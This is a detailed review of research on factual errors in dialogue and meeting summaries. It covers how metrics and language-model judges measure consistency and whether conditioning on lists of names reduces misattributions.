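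Such errors are common in difficult recordings. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (Cornell, Boeddeker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed two meeting transcription competitions, using an error rate that counts both wrong words and words credited to the wrong speaker. Even the best systems had error rates above 30% on recordings of dinner parties. On short office meetings, the rates ranged from about 11% to about 70%.

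To test how much transcription errors affect summaries, Cornell and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash summarize the transcripts of the office meetings. GPT-4o then graded each summary against a correct transcript. Surprisingly, transcripts with about half the words wrong led to summaries graded roughly as high as those from much better transcripts. Across individual meetings, however, the grade for factual consistency fell as the error rate rose, with a moderate correlation of −0.54.

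Language models can evidently make up for many wrong words, but the result is weaker evidence that they can make up for wrong speakers. The researchers also damaged correct transcripts on purpose. They report a clear drop in quality for two versions missing half their words, but not for a version in which they only assigned speakers at random. Gemini was told to say who said what, so its summaries of that version must have credited many remarks to the wrong people. GPT-4o's grades probably didn't reflect many of these errors.

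One remedy is to let participants correct the transcript during the meeting. In the system that He and colleagues built, people see short running summaries and can point out, for instance, that Rosa, not Sara, mentioned a risk. A language model then finds the passage and changes the speaker label, and the system uses the recording to better recognize Rosa's voice later. This cut the amount of speech credited to the wrong person by 53% in tests with simulated users, but those users knew the true transcript, while real participants would have to remember what was said. Correct labels also don't guarantee a correct summary. The researchers saw GPT-4o make subtle mistakes even with accurate transcripts.

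### The end of long summaries

Errors may also accumulate as a model writes. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (Yang, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) studied summaries of documents, including encyclopedia articles, research papers and government reports, but no dialogues. The researchers divided long summaries into five equal parts and used another model to score how well the source supported the facts in each.

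When Llama 3.1 8B summarized Wikipedia articles of about 8,000 tokens, the score fell from 0.76 in the first part of the summary to 0.61 in the last. Scores for Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini also declined towards the end, but those for Mistral 7B generally did not. Scores for human-written summaries of news articles dipped in the middle and then recovered, so the decline isn't simply a feature of summaries.

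Yang and colleagues suggest that, as a model writes, it attends more to its own earlier sentences and less to the source. They found this shift in Llama but not in Mistral, which fits their explanation but is only a correlation. Summarizing a document in pieces and merging the results reduced the gap between the last fifth and the rest from 10.3 points to 2.0.

Some evidence also comes from conversations. In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five language models for bullet points on a given topic from up to ten artificial conversations or news articles. Later points were generally less accurate. They report that up to 75% of the content was hallucinated for conversations, but this includes points that were off-topic or too general even when the source supported them, so it is not a rate of invented facts.

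Invented statements and added explanations also occurred mostly at the end of Ramnath and colleagues' summaries, which were much shorter, at two to nine sentences. Llama's closing comments look more like the result of a tendency to write conclusions than of a gradual loss of attention to the source. Misattributions were most common in the middle, so a decline towards the end explains them less well than it explains added content.

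### What a list of names could change

A correct list of names could make a model less likely to invent names, which it learns to do from its reference summaries, and less likely to leave out a speaker whose name is unfamiliar. The list could not give names more weight in the loss, show who "I" is or which turn overrides another, correct the speaker labels in a transcript, or prevent an unsupported closing comment about people already on the list.

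## How is factual consistency measured, and how far can the measures be trusted?

Counting errors by hand is slow, so researchers usually score dialogue summaries automatically and have people check only a sample. The most common score, ROUGE, compares a summary with a human-written reference, not with the conversation. Newer measures compare the summary with the conversation. Some match people's judgments better, but they still fail to detect many errors about who did what.

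### Shared words and shared names

ROUGE-1 counts the words that a summary shares with the reference, and ROUGE-2 counts the shared pairs of adjacent words. Recall (R) is this count divided by the number of words or pairs in the reference, and precision (P) is the count divided by the number in the summary. Papers usually report F1 = 2PR / (P + R), which combines the two. ROUGE-L applies the same formula to the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them.

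If the reference is "Larry called Betty" and a model writes "Betty called Larry", ROUGE-1 is 1.0 because all three words match, although the summary reverses who called whom. ROUGE-2 is 0 because the sentences share no two-word sequence. ROUGE-L is 0.33 because the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both sentences is only one word out of three.

The low ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L scores reflect the changed word order, whether or not the meaning has changed. A correct paraphrase scores no better:

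| Summary | Faithful? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Entity precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Betty called Larry" | No | 1.00 | 0 | 0.33 | 1.0 |
| "Betty got a call from Larry" | Yes | 0.44 | 0 | 0.22 | 1.0 |

Swapping two names lowers ROUGE-2 only slightly in a longer summary. A 23-word summary, the average length in SAMSum, has 22 word pairs, and the swap changes at most 4 of them. If everything else matched the reference, ROUGE-2 would still be at least 0.82. BART's ROUGE-2 on SAMSum is only about 0.3, largely because there are many ways to select and word the same content.

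Entity precision, the last column of the table, is the share of entities in the summary that also occur in the source. Betty and Larry both appear in Hannah's chat, so the reversed sentence scores 2/2. Like any comparison of names, this measure can detect an invented name, such as John, but not a mix-up between people who appear in the source.

*DialSummEval* (Gao and Wan, 2022) compared ROUGE and many other metrics with human ratings. Three students rated the factual consistency of summaries of 100 SAMSum chats on a scale of 1 to 5, including the human references and the output of 13 systems. A simple program that copies three long passages from the chat had the highest average rating, 4.39, but the lowest ROUGE-1, 0.30. An early neural model had a higher ROUGE-1, 0.36, but a consistency rating of only 2.10.

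Across all 14 sources of summaries, the correlation between average ROUGE-1 and average consistency was 0.42, where 1 would be perfect. The human references help raise this figure because they score 1.0 on ROUGE-1 when compared with themselves. Without them, the published averages give a correlation of 0.32.

But the same averages give 0.86 for the nine systems built on pre-trained models such as BART, so ROUGE may be a fair guide to consistency among similar systems, at least in this sample. Wang's team and, in 2023, Zhu and colleagues found the opposite for variants of BART, which had both higher ROUGE scores and higher error rates than the original.

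A good average can also hide individual errors. In one of Gao and Wan's examples, Ola is running late and Kurt tells her to call him, but BART's summary reads "Kurt will call her". The summary still has a ROUGE-1 of 0.69, well above the best average any system had reached on SAMSum.

### Entailment and question answering

A text entails a statement if anyone who accepts the text should accept the statement too. Entailment metrics use a model trained to recognize this relation to check whether the conversation entails parts of the summary. One such metric, FactCC, classifies each summary sentence as consistent or inconsistent and reports the share that are consistent. Another, DAE, predicts whether the conversation entails each grammatical link between words in the summary, such as the link that makes "Betty" the subject of "called". In principle, DAE should catch the error in "Betty called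 Larry", since nothing in the chat indicates that Betty was the caller.

Question-answering metrics work more like a reading test. QAFactEval, for example, has these steps:

1. Software selects the names and noun phrases in the summary, such as "Betty".
2. One model writes a question to which that phrase is the answer, such as "Who called Larry?"
3. A second model answers the question from the conversation.
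4. A similarity score compares the answer with the original phrase, and a low score indicates an error.

Hannah's chat doesn't mention anyone calling Larry, so "Betty" should fail. "Larry emailed Betty" is harder to catch because the answer to "Who emailed Betty?" could well be "Larry", which would match, and the method generates no question about the verb.

SummaQA generates questions from the conversation and tries to answer them from the summary. QuestEval does this and also the reverse. Gao and Wan calculated each metric's correlation with the consistency ratings in two ways. One was across the 14 sources, using each source's average scores. The other was across the 14 summaries of each chat, with the resulting correlations averaged over the chats.

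| Metric | Method | Between averages | Within a chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | Words shared with the reference | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| FactCC | Entailment of sentences | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| DAE | Entailment of grammatical links | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| FEQA | Questions from the summary | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| SummaQA (confidence version) | Questions from the conversation | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| QuestEval | Questions from both | 0.85 | 0.39 |
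| BARTScore | Probability of the summary given the conversation, according to BART | 0.62 | 0.44 |

QuestEval did very well at ranking systems but was hardly better than ROUGE-1 at ranking summaries of the same chat. The two entailment metrics did worse than ROUGE-1 on the second task. Gao and Wan suggest that training on text unlike dialogue and having to judge each summary one sentence at a time made these metrics less accurate.

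Zhu and colleagues tested whether DAE and QAFactEval could identify the type of error in the 1,340 summary sentences they had labelled. They used F1, which is 1 if a method finds every error of a type without false alarms. QAFactEval scored 0.45 for wrong people and things, 0.23 for wrong circumstances such as times and places, 0.11 for wrong pronouns and 0 for wrong verbs. DAE scored 0.32 for people and things and close to 0 on the other three. DAE failed partly because the researchers had to convert its grammatical links into error types with hand-written rules that didn't cover every type.

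Their own methods did no better overall. One replaced each name, noun phrase or verb in a summary with alternatives from the chat, and reported an error if a summarization model gave enough of the alternatives a higher probability than the original. It scored at most 0.37 for people and things. For another, they trained a classifier on correct sentences into which they had inserted errors. The classifier was 98% accurate on further sentences of this kind, but on real summaries its F1, averaged over five groups of errors and "no error", was 0.24. Combining four methods raised the average only to 0.26.

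### Can a metric recognize a corrected summary?

Gao and colleagues tested metrics more directly in *Reference Matters*, using a collection in which students had corrected every faulty summary. A reliable metric should give the corrected version a higher score. For the 793 faulty SAMSum summaries, FactCC gave both versions the same score in 93% of pairs, and DAE did so in 97%. BARTScore was higher for the corrected version in 25% of pairs and for the faulty one in 22%. QuestEval was higher for the faulty version in 47% of pairs and for the corrected one in only 30%. Results on DialogSum were about as poor.

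This result is compatible with QuestEval's correlation of 0.85 because the two tests compared different kinds of summaries. Gao and Wan's systems included early neural networks whose summaries were often wrong and easy to distinguish from BART's. In the second test, the students changed as few words as possible. Conditioning BART on a list of names may also change only a few words, so the second test better shows whether these metrics could detect an improvement.

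Gao and colleagues also tested models that correct summaries automatically. They compared each model's edits with the students' edits, using a version of F1 that gives precision more weight than recall, on a scale from 0 to 100. The best scores were 15.7 on SAMSum and 10.3 on DialogSum.

The best SAMSum model was a version of T5 trained first on summaries with artificially swapped names, numbers, dates and pronouns, and then on the students' corrections. It scored 24 for coreference errors, 16 for wrong people and things, and 14 for wrong verbs. It corrected no errors in negation, in words like "may", or in the links between statements. These scores somewhat understate the model's performance, because a summary can have several good corrections and the students wrote only one.

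In most cases, automatic metrics gave higher scores to models trained to turn a faulty summary into the dataset's reference summary. These models did badly when compared with the students' edits, with overall scores below 5, because they made many changes unrelated to the errors. A researcher who relied on the metrics would therefore have chosen the wrong training method.

### Language models as judges

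Another approach is to ask a language model whether a summary is consistent with the conversation. In *TofuEval*, Tang and colleagues tested this on 1,479 summaries of media interviews and city council meetings. Five language models wrote the summaries, each about one topic in the conversation, and linguists labelled all 3,966 summary sentences.

The researchers measured balanced accuracy, which averages the share of consistent sentences that a judge passes and the share of inconsistent ones that it catches. Random guessing would score about 50%. Plain accuracy can be misleading when most items belong to one class. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (Asgari, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a checklist for security reports that passed only 5.6% of correct reports and caught 98.6% of flawed ones. On a test set in which 90% of reports were flawed, its plain accuracy would be 89%, but its balanced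 accuracy would be only 52%.

Tang and colleagues conclude that language models judge factual consistency poorly and that specialized metrics can outperform them. But a specialized metric beat GPT-4 in only one of four settings. On sentences about the main topics of interviews, AlignScore scored 69.2% and GPT-4 scored 64.9%. GPT-4 had the highest score on main topics in meetings (67.5%) and on marginal topics in both interviews (80.2%) and meetings (90.3%). The specialized metrics also had an advantage, because the researchers set their thresholds using labelled examples from the same dataset, while GPT-4 saw no examples. The smaller language models did much worse, and the four open ones mostly scored close to chance.

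GPT-4 caught fewer errors than the specialized metrics but raised fewer false alarms. All the judges were fairly good at detecting content absent from the conversation, which was common in summaries about marginal topics. They were worse at detecting facts attached to the wrong person or thing. Tang and colleagues think this explains the lower scores on main topics. This weakness is also a reason for caution when a language model's evaluation is the only evidence that a method reduces misattribution.

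Newer models are better judges of consistency, though the tests are not directly comparable. Asgari and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 146 human-labelled summaries of chats and meetings from the SummEdits dataset. When asked a single question about each summary, it passed 91.1% of the consistent ones and caught 76.0% of the inconsistent ones, a balanced accuracy of about 84%. Replacing that question with a checklist of ten raised the share caught to 83.6% but lowered the share of consistent summaries passed to 76.7%.

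*Listen to the Layers* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's agreement with human annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 84% of the annotators' agreement with each other. The model's agreement may still be low. If two annotators had a kappa of 0.5, which is typical of untrained annotators labelling dialogue errors, the model's would be 0.42. The 84% is also an average over five tasks, only one of which was SAMSum.

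Errors that researchers plant may be a poor substitute for real ones. The faulty summaries in SummEdits are edited versions of correct ones. BN, Shing and colleagues (*Fact-Controlled Diagnosis of Hallucinations in Medical Text Summarization*, 2025) compared planted and natural errors in summaries of conversations between patients and clinicians. They created the planted errors by removing facts from the conversations, so that summaries would contain unsupported content, and collected natural errors that language models had made unprompted. General-purpose detectors struggled with the clinical errors, and success on the planted errors did not reliably predict success on the natural ones. The team also built detectors that use a language model to count unsupported facts, and these did generalize well to the natural errors.

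The human labels are imperfect too. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries from two older datasets. Two adjudicators then reviewed cases in which both models disagreed with the human label, and sided with the models in 71% of these cases in one dataset and 87% in the other. The adjudicators saw written reasons for the models' verdicts but not for the human labels, which may have swayed them. Still, some of a model judge's apparent mistakes are probably mistakes in the labels.

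### Facts, sentences and whole summaries

A sentence can be partly right, so many recent evaluations split a summary into atomic facts, short statements that each make one claim. "Hannah needs Betty's number, but Amanda doesn't have it" contains two. Zhou and colleagues used the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 to split 50,400 summaries into about 1.1 million facts. Three other models checked that each fact came from its summary, and the researchers discarded the 0.22% that failed. DeepSeek-V3.2, which agreed with human labels more closely than six other candidate judges, then checked the remaining facts against the conversations.

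Splitting a summary into facts involves some interpretation. To turn "She needs to contact Larry" into a self-contained fact, the model has to replace "she" with a name. If the name is wrong, the split introduces an error that wasn't in the summary or hides one that was.

The summaries in this study contain about 22 facts on average. If 96% of facts are supported, roughly the rate for GPT-5, and errors are independent, then the share of summaries with no unsupported fact is

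0.96²² ≈ 0.41.

About 59% of the summaries would have at least one error, even though the summarizer could truthfully be described as 96% faithful.

Errors are rarely independent, however, so the error rate per fact doesn't determine the share of summaries that are faulty. A model that confuses Hannah with Amanda may get several facts wrong at once, and some conversations are harder than others. With 22 facts per summary and 4% of them unsupported, the average summary has 0.88 unsupported facts. That average would make 22% of summaries faulty if each faulty summary had exactly four unsupported facts, but 88% if none had more than one.

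*TofuEval* has labels for both sentences and summaries, so it gives an idea of how much errors cluster in practice. The summaries average 2.7 sentences. The middle column below shows how many summaries would contain an error if every sentence had the same independent chance of being wrong. The other figures are Tang and colleagues' averages over the five summarizers.

| Conversations and topics | Sentences with an error | Summaries expected to have an error | Summaries with an error |
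|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews, main topics | 17.5% | 40% | 37.2% |
| Interviews, marginal topics | 27.8% | 58% | 46.0% |
| Meetings, main topics | 14.4% | 34% | 30.4% |
| Meetings, marginal topics | 27.8% | 58% | 43.6% |

Fewer summaries had errors than would be expected if errors in different sentences were independent, especially for marginal topics. A summarizer that has little information about a topic may well produce several fabricated sentences in a row, concentrating the errors in fewer summaries. But summaries about marginal topics may be shorter than average, which would explain part of the gap.

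This arithmetic also shows that the results for Llama and GPT-5 are closer than they appear. Llama's summaries contained hallucinations 70% of the time, while 96% of the facts in GPT-5's summaries were supported. If a summary has 22 facts and errors are independent, a 70% rate of faulty summaries means that about 95% of facts are supported, although the two studies used different conversations and standards.

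A judge's false alarms accumulate in the same way. Asgari and colleagues point out that if each of ten checks wrongly fails 5% of correct outputs, only about 60% of correct outputs pass all ten. If each summary contains 22 facts, a judge that wrongly rejects 2% of supported facts would flag errors in 36% of error-free summaries. If the measured error rate is 4% of facts, such false alarms could account for half of it.

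### What would show that conditioning works?

To show that an entity list or another extra signal reduces factual errors, researchers would need to compare the same model with and without it on the same conversations. Annotators should check each summary against the conversation without knowing which version produced it. They should also label errors by type, because a single total would not show whether a list of names prevented only one kind of error, such as invented people. Automatic metrics are too weak to replace these labels.

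The sample also has to be large enough to detect a difference between versions. Detecting a fall in faulty summaries from 26% to 16% with 80% probability takes about 250 summaries from each version, by the usual formula for comparing two independent samples. Many human evaluations in this field cover 100 chats or fewer. Detecting a change in one type of error generally takes more summaries, because each type is rarer than errors as a whole.

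Summary length also affects the share of summaries that are fully supported. If a signal caused a model to write 10 facts instead of 22, with 96% of facts still supported, that share would rise from 41% to 66% even though individual facts were no more accurate. Reporting errors per fact removes this effect, but a shorter summary might also leave out the facts that are hardest to get right. A fair comparison would therefore use summaries of similar length and report how much of the important content they cover.

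Finally, the signal has to be available in real use. An oracle plan is taken from the reference summary, so it contains the people the human writer mentioned, sometimes in order. That can raise ROUGE even if every factual error remains, and it avoids any errors that a mistaken plan would introduce. Experiments with oracle plans can estimate how much a perfect plan would help, but the practical benefit depends on plans that a user supplies or a model predicts from the conversation alone.

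## Does telling the model which people to mention reduce errors?

A list of names helps a model leave less out, but there is little evidence that the list alone makes the model's statements more accurate. Liu and Chen gave BART the names of everyone in each of 50 SAMSum chats. The number of summaries with missing information fell from 17 to 6, but the number with wrong references, such as an act credited to the wrong person, stayed at 11. That number fell to 8 only after they also changed the model and its training data.

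### Building the list

A conversation has many acceptable summaries, but SAMSum has only one for each chat. In one of Liu and Chen's examples, John has missed a college reunion, and Mary tells him that Tony and Bell have split up. In BART's summary, Mary sent John some gossip and John missed the reunion. Both statements are accurate, but the summary leaves out the gossip itself. When given the list John, Mary, Tony, Bell, the model added that Tony and Bell had split up and that Bell had met someone new.

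The training lists come from the reference summaries:

1. Named entity recognition software finds the people's names in the chat and in its reference.
2. A name stays on the list only if it occurs in both.
3. The names go in the order in which the reference first mentions them.
4. A separator token joins the list to the chat, and BART trains on the combined input.

The loss is the same as in ordinary fine-tuning, except that the list C is now an extra condition:

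L = −Σ log p(rₜ | r₁, …, rₜ₋₁, D, C)

As before, rₜ is the t-th token of the reference and D is the chat. Names still have no more weight than other words, but the model has more information for each prediction. If the list is Hannah, Betty, Amanda, Larry, the model can learn to begin with Hannah and mention Larry near the end.

The names in a training list follow their order in the reference summary, so the list can also contain a clue about who did what. For example, if the reference begins with "Larry called Betty", the list begins with Larry, and the model could learn to make the first name the subject of the first sentence without using the chat to work out who called. This clue isn't available in real use because there is no reference summary.

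Liu and Chen therefore use two other kinds of list after training. A comprehensive list has everyone in the chat, in order of first appearance, including people whom the speakers only mention. A focus list has one person, whom the user chooses. For Hannah's chat, the lists are:

| List | Source of the names | Names |
|---|---|---|
| Training list | People in both the chat and the reference, in the reference's order | Hannah, Betty, Amanda, Larry |
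| Comprehensive list | Everyone in the chat, in the chat's order | Hannah, Betty, Amanda, Larry |
| Focus list | One person | Hannah, for example |

The first two lists are identical here because the reference mentions all four people in the same order as the chat. The reference mentions everyone in 461 of the 819 test chats. In the other 358, the comprehensive list includes people the reference leaves out.

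In all of these cases the names are part of the encoder's input. *PromptSum* (2023) also takes this approach and contrasts it with methods in which the decoder writes a chain of entities before the summary.

### Coreference and exchanged names

Hannah's list fits a summary in which Larry called Betty and one in which Amanda texted Larry equally well. Liu and Chen made two further changes that deal more directly with who did what. First, they ran coreference software on each chat and added a layer to the encoder that shares information among words that refer to the same person, such as "Larry" and "him".

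Second, they added 4,000 training examples, each made by exchanging the names of two people of the same gender throughout both the chat and the reference. In Hannah's chat, for example, Amanda would then need Betty's number and Hannah wouldn't have it. The reference still fits the chat as well as before, but a model that had come to associate the name "Hannah" with asking for things would get the wrong answer, so training should weaken the association. Jia and colleagues later showed that BART's summaries do depend on the choice of names.

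### Human error counts

Linguistic analysts read 50 test chats and the summaries from each version of the model, in randomized order, and noted which of four faults each summary had. The faults included "missing information" (content in the reference but not in the summary), "wrong references" (acts credited to the wrong person, or any other information unfaithful to the chat) and "incorrect reasoning" (a wrong conclusion). Each focus list had one speaker, chosen at random. The oracle lists, like the training lists, came from the reference summaries.

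| List | Coreference and exchanged names | Average words | Missing information | Wrong references | Incorrect reasoning | Wrong gendered pronoun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain BART) | No | 21.3 | 17 | 11 | 10 | 2 |
| Comprehensive | No | 26.5 | 6 | 11 | 12 | 2 |
| Comprehensive | Yes | 27.1 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Focus | No | 15.4 | 16 | 14 | 13 | 5 |
| Focus | Yes | 15.9 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 3 |
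| Oracle | No | 21.0 | 6 | 7 | 9 | 1 |
| Oracle | Yes | 19.8 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 1 |

The drop in summaries with missing information, from 17 to 6, is probably too large to be chance. Length explains some of it, since summaries with the comprehensive list were about a quarter longer than BART's. But summaries with oracle lists were no longer than BART's, and only 6 of those lacked information too. A list of names can evidently improve coverage without adding words, although an oracle list has an unfair advantage because it names exactly the people in the reference, which defines what counts as missing.

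The comprehensive list alone did not reduce either of the two main kinds of factual error, wrong references and incorrect reasoning. It arguably helped a little, because the summaries were longer and wrong references per hundred words fell by about a fifth, though incorrect reasoning per hundred words hardly changed. A whole summary was still as likely to contain a wrong reference as before.

With coreference and exchanged names added, the counts fell to 8 and 9, compared with 11 and 10 for plain BART. These differences could be due to chance. The most favourable explanation for the drop from 11 to 8 is that the full system corrected three of BART's wrong references and introduced no new ones. Even then, if each change were equally likely to go either way, all three would go the same way a quarter of the time.

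Even if the improvement is real, the list may not have caused it. The two additions, coreference and exchanged names, don't require a list, and Liu and Chen did not test a model that had both but no list. Comparing their results for the comprehensive list with and without the additions suggests that the additions caused the improvement.

Two evaluators also rated the summaries for consistency with the chat, on a scale rescaled to 0–1. The average rose from 0.71 for BART to 0.74 with the comprehensive list and 0.78 with the two additions. Ratings for informativeness rose much more, from 0.70 to 0.83 and 0.85.

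Factual errors were fewest with oracle lists, with 7 wrong references for the list alone. The order of the names may have helped, and so may the omission of minor characters, whom the model would otherwise have had to write about.

The model still makes some errors when given a perfect list of people. In one chat, Jane asks David to let her know when he will get there. The full system had the right two names, coreference information and training on exchanged names. Given the oracle list, it wrote "Jane will let David know when she arrives." Given the comprehensive list, it wrote that Jane would let David know when he arrives. Both summaries have Jane informing David, when she had asked him to inform her.

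### When the list has one person

Focus lists led to more errors, even though the summaries were shorter. Without the two additions, 14 of the 50 summaries had wrong references and 13 had incorrect reasoning.

The printed examples suggest that one reason is how little can truthfully be written about a person who did almost nothing in the conversation. In one chat, Anne discovers that a man called Mark lied to her about his age, and Jane only asks who they are talking about. In one focus summary, Jane's friend lies to Jane. In another chat, Anna invites a group to her birthday party, and several people react with a thumbs-up or a smile. Adam has only asked whether there is any confirmed "data", but in a focus summary he is coming to the party.

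In a third example, Josh suspects that Stephen took Josh's notebook home by accident. Stephen can't find it, and Jack then realizes that he has it himself. In the focus summaries, the notebook belongs to Stephen. This error seems to come from making Stephen the centre of a story in which he only checked his bag or his house.

A better model might write that Jane said little, or write no summary about her. Training doesn't teach the model to do either, because every person on a training list appears in the reference summary. The model learns to mention everyone on the list.

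### Word overlap and control

Liu and Chen's highest ROUGE scores also depend on oracle lists, which contain names from the reference summary in the order they appear there. Plain BART scored 27.7 on ROUGE-2, BART with only the oracle list added scored 30.3, and the full system with the oracle list scored 31.7.

For comprehensive lists, the main results include only recall, which rewards longer summaries. ROUGE-1 recall was 53.6 for BART and 58.4 for the full system. An appendix gives F1 scores for the 461 chats whose reference summary mentions everyone and for the other 358. Weighted by number of chats, these average about 51.9 on ROUGE-1 and 26.2 on ROUGE-2, slightly below plain BART's 52.9 and 27.7. The F1 gains therefore disappear with a list that someone could use in practice. These scores are weak evidence about faithfulness, because a correct statement about someone the reference omits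 also lowers them.

*CTRLsum* (He, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) describes a more general method that makes the difference between overlap and accuracy clearer. It conditions BART on keywords of any kind, mostly for news articles. To make the training keywords, software picks the sentences in an article that share most with the reference summary, then keeps the words in them that also occur in the reference, leaving out function words and repetitions. The software puts these keywords in front of the article and randomly drops some during training, so that the model also learns to take information from the article itself. After training, a user supplies the keywords or a second model predicts them.

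The method lets users control which entities a summary mentions. When He and colleagues requested each entity in 100 news articles in turn, the requested entity appeared in 94.8% of the summaries, while ordinary BART's summaries mentioned 29.0% of these entities. On another 100 articles, crowd workers judged 99% of the summaries factually correct when the requested entity was important and 100% when it was unimportant. They judged 98% of BART's summaries correct, so requesting entities did not appear to reduce accuracy, but there was almost no room to improve it.

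He and colleagues also compared keywords predicted by a model with keywords taken from the reference summary. On news, the reference keywords raised ROUGE-2 from 22.4 to 40.4, but the average human rating for factual consistency was 4.6 out of 5 with either set, the same as for plain BART. A large gain in word overlap therefore need not bring a noticeable gain in consistency. The researchers caution, however, that ratings from non-experts may be unreliable, so small differences could have been missed.

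CTRLsum did poorly on SAMSum at first, with a ROUGE-2 of 10.9. After Liu and Chen fine-tuned it on the chats with their own lists of names, it scored 30.1 with oracle lists, almost the same as the 30.3 of their model with the list alone. The two systems also did about equally well on Liu and Chen's automatic consistency test.

### A classifier trained on swapped names

For that test, Liu and Chen trained a classifier to read a chat and a summary and decide whether the two were consistent. The reference summaries served as correct examples. To make incorrect ones, they altered the names in three ways, which "Hannah needs Betty's number" can illustrate:

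- Swapping two names in the summary gives "Betty needs Hannah's number".
- Replacing a name with that of someone else in the chat, of the same gender, gives "Amanda needs Betty's number".
- Replacing a name with one from other chats gives, for instance, "Monica needs Betty's number".

These alterations change only the summary and usually make it false, whereas the exchanged training examples change the chat too. The classifier had an F1 of 91% on altered and unaltered summaries it had not seen in training.

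It classified 77.4% of plain BART's summaries as consistent. The share rose to 79.0% with the comprehensive list, 80.8% when coreference was added, and 81.9% when exchanged names were also added. With focus lists, the share was lower than plain BART's, at 74.3% for the list alone and 76.2% for the full system.

The analysts' counts of wrong references give these figures some support. Both rank the versions in much the same order, with oracle lists at the top and focus lists at the bottom. The classifier also rejected 22.6% of BART's summaries, close to the 22% in which analysts found wrong references. But the two rates can match even if the classifier and the analysts fault different summaries, because false alarms can offset missed errors.

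The altered summaries are also a poor imitation of the errors that models make. Every example labelled incorrect is a human-written sentence in which only the names have changed. In BART's "she texted Larry last time at the park", the errors are in a pronoun and a verb, and the classifier never trained on false statements of that kind. Some of the artificial errors are also too easy to detect. A program could catch "Monica" just by checking whether the name occurs in the chat, and swapping names can leave oddities that give the error away, which a model's fluent mistakes don't have.

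A classifier can therefore be accurate on planted errors and still do poorly on real ones, as Zhu and colleagues found with their own. The full system's improvement of 4.5 percentage points, as measured by Liu and Chen's classifier, is some evidence that it confuses names less often, but hardly any evidence that it gets fewer verbs, pronouns or conclusions wrong.

### Correcting the names afterwards

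Liu and Chen (2022), in *Entity-based De-noising Modeling for Controllable Dialogue Summarization*, trained a model on artificial errors to correct names rather than only detect mistakes. They also reduced the list to a single name that the summary must begin with.

Their analysis of SAMSum helps explain why summaries centred on one person are difficult. About 90% of the human-written summaries begin with a person's name. In 62% of cases it is the first name in the chat, and in 94% it is one of the first two. A model trained on these summaries therefore has few examples that begin with anyone else.

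The repair model, BART, was trained to restore reference summaries in which names had been hidden or replaced at random and sentences sometimes shuffled. It received each damaged summary together with the chat. On validation data, it restored 92% of summaries correctly.

The repair model has two uses. The first is to create more training examples. The summarizer writes a new summary of a chat from the viewpoint of someone other than the person the reference summary begins with. Software hides all the names in the new summary, and the repair model fills them in. If its names match the summarizer's, the summary is added to the training data. This gave about 30% of the training chats an extra example.

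The second use is to edit finished summaries. In one chat, Ivan persuades Eric to come to the wedding of Ivan's brother. BART's summary said Ivan was going to the wedding of Eric's brother, and the repair model swapped the two names. It could also correct BART's "Amanda will text him" in Hannah's chat by replacing Amanda with Hannah. But it couldn't correct "she texted Larry last time at the park", because changing the name wouldn't make that sentence true. Liu and Chen leave pronouns to future work.

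People then checked 30 summaries from each version for names in the wrong place. When the summary had to begin with an unusual choice of person, 37% had an error at first, 27% with the extra training examples and 23% after editing as well. For ordinary BART, with no name supplied, editing lowered the share from 33% to 26%. Errors fell in both cases, but only by four summaries out of 30 in the first and two in the second.

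The results for ordinary BART also provide a direct check on automatic scoring. Liu and Chen used a separate repair model as a metric, counting a summary as accurate if all its names were right. It rated 88.5% of ordinary BART's summaries accurate, which implies an error rate of 11.5%. Human readers found name errors in 33% of a random sample of 30. Even in a sample that small, chance is unlikely to explain so wide a gap. The automatic measure apparently missed many of the name errors it was supposed to detect.

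By the same measure, a model trained with a name at the start did slightly worse than ordinary BART when used without one, scoring 85.3% compared with 88.5%. The extra training examples raised its score to 88.1%.

Liu and Chen soon moved on to a more flexible kind of control. In *Instructive Dialogue Summarization with Query Aggregations*, Wang, Liu and Chen (2023) described control by names as too limited and trained a model to follow written instructions, such as a question about the chat or a target length. Volunteers rated the faithfulness of summaries of 30 SAMSum chats on a scale up to 5. The instruction-following model averaged 4.13, BART 3.85, the human-written summaries 4.34 and ChatGPT 4.52. ChatGPT had no list of names, so a more capable model may improve faithfulness more than a list does, although ChatGPT's summaries were also the least concise.

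### Name lists for meeting assistants

A list of names could also help when the source is a recording. SAMSum chats include each speaker's name, correctly spelled, but a meeting assistant may have to infer names from the audio. An organization's staff list could supply the correct spellings, which the recording doesn't contain.

In *OSynth*, Porada, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) tested two meeting assistants with this kind of help, one built from OpenAI's models and one from Google's Gemini models. They used language models and speech synthesis to create 160 fictional organizations and 570 hours of meetings, along with emails, slides and staff lists. Because they generated everything from a common plan, they knew who had said what and who was responsible for each task. They evaluated the assistants on 238 of the meetings.

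Each system summarized the meetings first from the audio alone and then with additional material, including its own notes on earlier meetings, staff names and roles, emails, agendas and short voice samples from each person. The systems received this material in their prompts or as extra audio, without fine-tuning.

In one meeting, a task belonged to an engineer called Devon Ashby. The OpenAI system assigned it to "Bevan" from the audio alone, to "Devin" with notes on earlier meetings, and to Devon Ashby with all the material. In another meeting, it assigned Darren Okafor's task to "Ryan", although nobody of that name was there. With the extra material, it again assigned the task to the right person.

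| Measure | OpenAI, audio only | OpenAI, all material | Gemini, audio only | Gemini, all material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical terms and product names recovered in the transcript | 68.4% | 77.8% | 80.9% | 84.1% |
| Tasks assigned to the right person | 48.5% | 69.0% | 6.9% | 63.0% |
| Speaker given the same name across meetings | 22.0% | 47.6% | 26.5% | 34.9% |
| Faithfulness of summaries, from 1 to 5 | 3.10 | 3.40 | 3.02 (50 meetings) | 2.88 (50 meetings) |

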